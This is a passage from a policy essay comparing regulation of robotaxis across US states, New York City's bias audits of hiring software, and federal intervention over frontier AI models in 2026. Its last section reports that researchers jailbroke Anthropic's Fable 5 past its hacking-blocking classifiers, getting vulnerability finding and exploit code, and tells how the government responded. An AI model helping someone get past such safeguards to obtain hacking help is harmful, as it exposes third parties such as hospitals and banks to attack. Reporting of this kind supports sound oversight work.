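The new rules also close a gap in monitoring. Companies with a deployment permit previously did not have to report crashes to the DMV, although they had to report them to the federal government. When cars got stuck in traffic, the DMV learned of it from social media and the news.

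### Declarations in Arizona and Texas

Arizona requires much less. A company submits a written statement that its driverless cars can obey traffic law and come to a safe stop if the system fails, along with a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the cars.

Texas required no state authorization for driverless services until May 28, 2026. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the change to cases in which robotaxis blocked first responders. Companies now need an authorization, but the process is closer to registration than to review. According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the applicant declares that its vehicles can obey traffic law, can stop safely after a failure, and have a recording device and insurance. The applicant also certifies that it has given the state its plan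 for emergency workers. The authorization is free and does not expire.

Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, the department "shall approve" any application that meets the formal requirements. The city of Dallas asked the department to require companies' crash histories, but the department replied in *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) that the law did not allow it to. Cities cannot impose their own rules either.

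Texas can restrict or suspend a service for endangering the public only if its driving has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. The department must first send the company its evidence and allow a reasonable time for repairs. If the company certifies that it has fixed the problem, the process ends. Otherwise the department issues a decision, which takes effect only after the company has had ten days to ask for a review. The department can, however, suspend a company immediately for failing to update its paperwork. Texas relies mainly on traffic police, insurance and lawsuits to deal with bad driving.

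### Crash rates in four cities

The best comparison of crash rates comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers over about 50 million Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024.

The main difficulty was finding comparable crashes, because Waymo had to report almost any contact to the federal government, while human drivers leave around half of their crashes unreported. The researchers began with 977 incidents from all the companies running such vehicles. They removed those that happened off public roads or under human control, and those that were not really crashes. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159,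 of which 64 involved a Waymo with no driver.

The researchers calculated the human baseline by dividing the number of police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years by federal figures for miles driven. They left out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%) and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the researchers counted every uncertain case against Waymo. The injury figure somewhat overstates Waymo's safety, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had no occupants who could be injured. No Waymo crash was fatal, but human drivers in the study were involved in a fatal crash only about once every 45 million miles, so an average human might well have driven Waymo's distance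 without one.

| City | Waymo service began | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2024 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is greatest in Phoenix, where the rules are light, and much smaller in San Francisco, where they are strict. Permits cannot explain the gap, since Los Angeles has the same permits as San Francisco and Waymo's advantage there is nearly as large as in Phoenix. Most of the gap exists because human drivers crash about half as often per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Part of that difference may arise because Arizona's threshold for police-reported crashes is $300 of damage, compared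 with $1,000 in California and Texas, so more minor human crashes enter the Phoenix figures.

Austin was the one city where Waymo did worse, but it had too few crashes there to be evidence against light rules. Waymo had two crashes in roughly 560,000 miles, and average human drivers would also have had about two. Its true crash rate in Austin could be anything from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. The service was also new there, whereas in Phoenix Waymo drove 20.9 million miles in 2024, after four years of practice.

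Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers could not adjust for this difference in road type because nobody has published how many miles Waymo drove on each type of street.

A failure in one state can also lead to changes in cars in every other state. In April 2026 a Waymo car drove into floodwater in Texas, as ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports, and the company then recalled about 3,500 vehicles. A comparison between states will not show any benefit they share from such changes.

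Waymo is also the only company that publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Its record shows that a careful company can do well under either set of rules, but not how a careless one would behave in Texas, which matters more for judging an approval requirement.

### Cruise and the missing part of the video

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, to expand to round-the-clock commercial service. Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire truck. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles had no formal power except to suspend or revoke Cruise's permit, which it considered too drastic, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

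On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw the pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then moved again, dragging the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. According to the California State Assembly briefing, it acted after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. Cruise never got the permits back, and in late 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding the company.

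California's reviews did not prevent the crash, which happened less than two months after the commission approved Cruise's expansion. But the state's power to take Cruise's cars off the road gave the company a strong reason to tell the truth, and let officials penalize it when they concluded that it had not. Under a purely voluntary arrangement, Cruise could have kept its cars on the road while it argued about the video.

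Cruise might have stopped anyway. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Teoh and colleagues say that crash and Cruise's were enough to damage public confidence and shut down the companies' programs. But market pressure wasn't the only force acting on Uber either, because Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing within days, even though the state had light rules.

In an earlier California case, halting a company's tests probably did little to improve safety. In October 2021 a test car from Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign after a rounding error shut down its driving system. The DMV quickly revoked the company's permit. Federal regulators later found that Pony.ai had corrected the code immediately after the crash and that its three affected cars did not need to stay off the road. The company regained permission to test with a safety driver but has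 since left California and now operates in China.

### Waymo's two freeway stops

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. It suspended them in several cities in May 2026 after its cars drove into closed construction zones. SFist (2026) reported the suspension as the company's own decision, but the DMV later referred to a restriction that followed incidents on May 18, so the pause may not have been entirely voluntary. Waymo filed a federal recall covering 3,871 vehicles and updated their software. According to KPRC AM 950's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026), the update improved how the cars recognized scenes and chose routes. Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July.

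Even after the repair, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 south of San Francisco on November 5. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on November 11. According to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026), the ban covers both rides and driverless testing. It will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

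This order was much narrower than the one against Cruise, because the April 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a company by area, type of road, hours or fleet size. Waymo kept providing more than half a million passenger trips a week on ordinary streets. A regulator that can stop just the dangerous part of a service can act sooner, because a mistaken order does less harm. Texas could not have acted as quickly under its procedure, and it might have struggled to show that serious injury was likely, since the incident on Route 101 hurt nobody.

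Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else it offered them. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order had no legal force. Cruise, which had also been running driverless cars in Texas and Arizona, similarly ended all its driverless operations in 2023, in the same month as its California suspension.

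The timing suggests that the order mattered. The incidents of November 5 and 6 did not lead Waymo to announce a national pause, and the pause became public on the same day as the order. But a video of the car on Interstate 280 had also spread widely by then, and Waymo, which had suspended freeway rides in several cities in May, might have done so again under public pressure alone. In California, at least, the order meant that Waymo could no longer decide for itself when the cars were ready to return, as it had in July, when it brought them back too early.

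As of early December, no news outlet had reported that Waymo's cars were back on the freeways. Taking them off the freeways corrects how Waymo uses the cars, but it does not show that Waymo has fixed their software.

### Whether other states benefit

Phoenix and Austin received a safety measure that neither Arizona nor Texas had to investigate, pay for or defend in court. The measure probably benefits third parties such as road workers and police officers most.

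The pause may also have done some harm. The 68% figure excludes freeways, and no comparable study shows whether Waymo drives more safely on them than people do. If it does overall, despite its trouble with construction zones, sending its passengers back to human drivers makes them less safe. Riders in Phoenix bear that risk because of a decision by officials they cannot vote out.

Texas benefits from California's permit review only when a company operates in both states and chooses to treat them alike. Tesla launched its Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel, in Austin in September 2026 (Associated Press, *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin*, 2026). According to the June California briefing, Waymo was the only company with a deployment permit, so no California agency had approved a public driverless service from Tesla by then. A company can avoid California's review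 by not operating there, and companies with weak evidence have the most reason to do so.

### What the permits cost

Waymo began driverless public service in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022, even though San Francisco is much closer to its headquarters. Permits are one possible reason for the later start, but the cities also differ in their streets and weather.

Review times for the fare permit are a more exact measure of delay. The California Public Utilities Commission took 241 days to approve Waymo's first application, in August 2023. Two later applications to expand the service took 42 and 54 days. The most recent application, which covered more of the state and a new vehicle, took 198 days, and the review ended in August 2026. Waymo had waited 68 days after the DMV's approval to file it.

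It is unclear what the long review in 2026 corrected. In May, three months into the review, the commission's staff asked how Waymo kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and protected riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its procedures two weeks later, and approval took another three months. The delay may have done little harm. CBS News reported that Waymo had planned to take its first riders in San Diego in mid-2026, so the approval came only slightly later than the company had hoped.

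The review also gave Waymo's competitors a chance to object. San Diego's transit agency, which regulates taxis there, and its taxicab committee argued that robotaxis would hurt the taxi trade. The commission's staff rejected these objections as outside the scope of the review, which is some evidence that the taxi industry had not captured the commission. But the staff also set aside the agency's worry that stalled cars could block streets and trolley tracks, because road safety is the DMV's responsibility.

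During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets. Waymo has since updated its software to handle dead traffic lights better, and since July 2026 California has required companies to answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds. Unlike the mayor's call, which was informal oversight and dealt with one night, the rule applies to every company and every later emergency.

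In San Francisco, Waymo had 0.96 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. As a rough estimate, if a delay meant that people drove five million miles there instead of Waymo, it would cause about five extra injury crashes. But Waymo cars in California carried passengers for only 53% of their miles between 2023 and September 2025. If two Waymo miles replace one human mile, the delay would cause fewer than two extra injury crashes. The true number is probably between these estimates, since human taxi drivers also drive many miles without passengers.

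### Driverless trucks

California's rules have delayed trucks much more than taxis. Until April 2026 the state did not allow driverless testing or deployment of vehicles over 10,000 pounds. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this with Texas, where autonomous trucking advanced significantly in the meantime. Mogg's *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* (2026) reported that by October 2026 autonomous semi-trucks were sharing Texas roads with ordinary traffic, some without a backup driver.

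A company can now deploy heavy self-driving trucks in California, but it must first drive 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one. At least 100,000 miles of each stage must be in California. Twenty trucks each driving 100,000 miles a year would complete one stage in three months, and a company already working in Texas can count many of the miles it has driven there. The earlier ban was a greater obstacle than this requirement because it kept companies out however good their evidence was.

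Texas's lighter rules also help California, because they produce road experience that California's regulators can examine. Texas residents carried more of the early risk, but if the trucks work well, they will also have benefited first.

The delay in California may continue because the Teamsters union has sued to overturn the truck rules (Teamsters 2026). It argues that the DMV did not properly study the danger from 80,000-pound driverless vehicles before allowing them. The union also represents truck drivers, whose jobs these vehicles threaten, but its safety argument could still be right. A heavy truck at freeway speed can do far more damage than a taxi on a city street, and Waymo's good record comes entirely from taxis on city streets.

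## New York City's audits of automated hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated hiring software until an independent auditor has tested it for bias, but they may then use it whatever the auditor finds. The law is weaker than California's arrangement, in which regulators can order cars off the freeway when they judge them unsafe. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023. According to Wright and colleagues in *Null Compliance* (2024), no other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

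### What the law requires

The law applies to software that scores, ranks or sorts people who have applied for a job or a promotion in the city. An employer that uses such a tool must have had it audited within the past year and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice of the tool's use and the characteristics it assesses. A general notice on a careers page is enough, so the employer has to wait the ten days only once.

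The rules in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) exclude auditors who helped build or sell the tool or who have a financial stake in the employer or vendor. However, the employer or vendor normally pays for the audit. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

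The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. For each group of applicants, the auditor divides the selection rate, which is the share who advance, by the highest selection rate of any group. Groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. American enforcement agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a ratio on either side of 0.8 does not settle a legal case.

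*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8, which just meets the rule. If the tool also rejected 20 people who had not stated their sex, the true ratio could be different. It would be 0.67 if all 20 were women, because only 40 of 120 women would have advanced, and 0.96 if all 20 were men. The published audit would show 0.8 in either case, with a note that it left out 20 people. The city does not let auditors guess applicants' sex, for instance from their names.

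For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. But employers set their own cut-offs, which may be much higher. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, and the employer interviews the 20 top scorers, 15 of whom are men. The audit shows a ratio of 1.0, meaning the groups are equal, although women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

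Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio that a hiring tool must meet. The city's rules include an example audit of a hypothetical tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer that posted those results would have complied with the law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different city agency enforces them.

### Few employers published an audit

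Wright and colleagues measured compliance by searching as a job applicant would. In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The students could not see notices that employers send after someone applies, so they probably undercounted notices. The share of employers with an audit may be too high, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers already known to have posted one.

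These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that test. An employer that gives a software score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight is exempt, but it would be covered if it gave the score slightly more weight. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or exempt from it, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

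In interviews for a companion study, several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Another employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. Withholding an audit may be sensible legal advice, because posting a bad ratio could help somebody sue, while hiding it risks a fine that the city has rarely tried to impose. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, which assumes that the city penalizes an employer for every day of the year.

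Withholding would also make the tools look better in the published results than they are. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but the auditors interviewed thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. Their estimate warrants some caution because they earn their living from audits, but they have also seen results that nobody else has.

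### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The 116 audits, in 44 reports, covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report estimates that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how many companies are evading it.

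In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. That figure is not directly comparable with nine in 386, because a full audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations) and is counted in the 53% if any one of them is low. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall.

The more serious problem is missing data. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several cases the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the possible range of a group's true selection rate. If the group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* further applicants are unknown, the rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). The rate is at the lower limit if, as in the earlier example, all the unknown applicants belonged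 to the group and the tool rejected them all.

At the lower limit, 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8. This limit assumes the worst case for each group separately, which cannot be true of every group at once. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. These figures show that a published ratio above 0.8 is often poor evidence that a tool is fair, but they do not estimate how many tools discriminate.

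Some audits contained almost no information about the tool. The law allows auditors to use test data when there are too few real applicants, and one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. An employer may also rely on data pooled from several companies, even if few of the applicants in it are its own. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers found 2024 audits to follow only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

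### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches.

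Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting conducts such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these breaches concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the public posting. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published something. They were probably among the more willing to comply, and the comparison doesn't cover employers that published nothing.

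The city mostly waited for complaints, and received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance blog RiskTemplate. Rejected applicants seldom know that software played a part, and those who did know would have struggled to complain. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department that enforces the law, and one caller was advised to complain to the employer.

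Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power but rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could have looked for violations without a change in the law.

DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, more help from the city's technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations nobody had complained about, to study why complaints were so rare, or to investigate all the possible breaches the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak because a department that waits for complaints will not find much evidence of non-compliance.

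Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since expanded DCWP's budget and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In autumn 2026 he set out a strategy for AI that stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. It is unclear how much of this effort will go to hiring tools. In August 2026, the department's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still gave July 2023 as a future date.

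### Coverage, enforcement and the missing pass mark

Weak enforcement is the easiest of the law's problems to fix, but enforcing the current law better would mainly improve employers' paperwork. If DCWP had caught all 17 possible breaches, the employers would have had to correct their audits and web pages but could have left their software unchanged.

The best explanation for the small number of audits is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and many told Wright and colleagues that it did not. Extra inspectors would not easily solve this, because they would have to establish how much weight a recruiter really gives to a score. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it. An inspector could check whether a system does this by looking at the software.

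A pass mark would give bad results a consequence, but a pass mark of 0.8 would be crude. In another example in the city's rules, seven of 17 Native American women advance, for a ratio of 0.79. With eight, the ratio would have been 0.90. Even if these women had exactly the same chance of advancing as the most selected group, luck alone would put their ratio below 0.8 about one time in four. An audit can include up to 23 ratios, so a strict pass mark would often fail a fair tool.

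The city lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which reduces this problem but hides the results for the smallest groups. In the reports that Wright and colleagues read, a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous applicants. A pass mark would also give employers with poor results another reason to decide that the law does not cover them. The city would probably have to fix the law's coverage first, or it might get even fewer audits.

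### What the law may have achieved

The strongest defense of Local Law 144 is that its main benefit would be hard to see. An employer that expects a bad audit may drop the tool or ask the vendor to fix it without leaving a public record of why. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but did not use them for jobs in New York because of the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports similar caution among employers. This is a change in use, but whether it lowers risk depends on what replaces the software. Recruiters may be more biased than the tool, and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

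The law has also created work for auditors, and Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing organizations in their collection. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their audit firm built to run the required tests, and problems with data and metrics that they want other legislators to avoid. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city let auditors decide how to access a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. That freedom allowed the random scores, but it also produced a public collection of good and bad methods that a later law could borrow from.

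### Suing over hiring software

An employer can be sued for discrimination whether or not it agrees that a rule covers it. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal suit over software that automatically rejected older applicants. According to the government's complaint, one applicant discovered this by applying again with a later date of birth and getting an interview.

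In a larger case, Mobley v. Workday, the defendant is a software vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in a federal court in California in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and been rejected every time. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of the task of rejecting applicants to it. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over nationwide to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

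The suit goes further than Local Law 144 in two ways. The law puts no duty on vendors, although a vendor can fix a tool for all its customers at once. The law's audits also cover only sex and race, so even a perfect audit would not have tested for bias by age or disability.

Lawsuits are slow and depend on somebody noticing the harm. An applicant can expose a fixed age limit by applying twice with different dates of birth. But if a tool only somewhat favors one group, the bias shows up only in figures for hundreds or thousands of applicants, which a rejected applicant does not have. Published audits could supply such figures for sex and race, but the risk of being sued gives employers a reason not to publish them. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body has offered a safe harbor, meaning protection from liability for employers that publish. Such protection would probably lead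 to more published audits, but it could also stop applicants from using the results in court.

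## United States review of frontier models in 2026

In June 2026 the US federal government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and slowed the release of one of OpenAI's. It has since refused to publish the rules it wrote for later cases. New York, by contrast, published its hiring rules but then barely enforced them.

### An order that disclaimed licensing

In April, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, and held it back from wide release. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. A model that scores above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

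The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners" that the two had chosen together. A power company with early access, for example, could look for flaws in its own systems before criminals had the same tool. The public might wait longer than 30 days, since the partners would receive the model first. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness.

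Finally, the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance. The section creates no power to block a model, but it does not stop an agency from using a power that it has, or thinks it has, under another law. The Commerce Department used such a power ten days later.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work, while anyone could use Fable 5. Fable's safeguards therefore had to keep the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them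 would still be far from anything dangerous.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards. Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past them (a jailbreak). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon was responding to a request from the administration.

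At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to do so and shared no details of the threat.

At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national could use either model, wherever that person lived, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that night.

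The letter relied on a 2018 export law and cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls this use of the law novel. Commerce had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the technology or source code behind it. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

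Two weeks later, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

### OpenAI's staged release

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

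OpenAI had been showing officials GPT-5.6 for about a month and knew it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On June 26 it released the model to about 20 companies. OpenAI said it was cooperating because this was the strongest path to a broad release, but that such a process should not become the long-term default. It argued that the restrictions kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

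The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. This was formally correct, because OpenAI had received a request and not an order, but the request came less than two weeks after the government had acted against a company that declined one.

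### What the directive corrected

The directive led to one clear change in the software, a new classifier that Anthropic trained to block the technique described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but also causes Fable 5 to flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Whether the change lowered risk depends on what the jailbreak had made available. Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says many weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the same demonstration code.

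If that is right, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable 5 stopped answering. They would not have to switch companies, because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same flaws.

This account comes from Anthropic, the company under restriction, which had strong commercial reasons to play down the jailbreak. There is little outside evidence, but most of it supports Anthropic's account. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. She thought the researchers had asked questions that anyone defending a system would normally ask. However, Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so she was not independently selected.

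More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter shows that many people in the profession opposed the restrictions, but it is not a test of the jailbreak. CAISI's assessment would be the most useful, because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the directive. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but a published CAISI report would be much better evidence than Anthropic's summary.

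Anthropic might also have fixed the jailbreak without the directive. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find jailbreaks, and it normally updates its classifiers to defend against them. Without the directive, it would probably have blocked this one eventually, though perhaps later or less thoroughly, and would almost certainly not have taken Fable 5 offline. The directive's most likely benefit was therefore a faster or broader patch for a minor weakness.

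Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and supply computing power for government tests. These promises could eventually matter more than the patch. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes users beyond tools they already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

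Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score close to zero on the first criterion. If both sides had agreed on such a scale before June 9, they could have spent that Friday running the same requests through weaker models instead of arguing about whether Anthropic was taking the problem seriously.

### The case for acting within a day

The government had good reason to worry about Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If a jailbreak had made those abilities available through Fable 5, anyone with an account could have used them, and many of the victims would have been third parties such as hospitals and banks. Officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak had opened up the model's full hacking abilities, but Anthropic says it exposed none unique to Mythos.

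According to Anthropic, many customers had complained that the existing safeguards blocked too much. Market pressure was therefore pushing the company to loosen them.

A separate concern was that a Chinese organization might have gained access to Mythos, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Such access would fit the letter's language about foreign intelligence services better than the jailbreak does. But it was unclear which organization might have gained access or how. A new classifier on Fable 5 also would not have fixed a leak of Mythos.

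On June 12 officials did not yet have the later test results. If they thought there was even a small chance that the jailbreak was serious, taking Fable 5 down for a weekend to find out was defensible. The privacy association IAPP quoted a senior White House official who called the export controls a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. The case for the shutdown weakened with each day the model stayed offline. Anthropic's technical staff were meeting officials at the Commerce Department by Monday, and giving the same task to a weaker model takes hours. Building and testing the new classifier accounts for some of the remaining time, but Commerce has not explained why users had to do without the whole model while Anthropic did that work.

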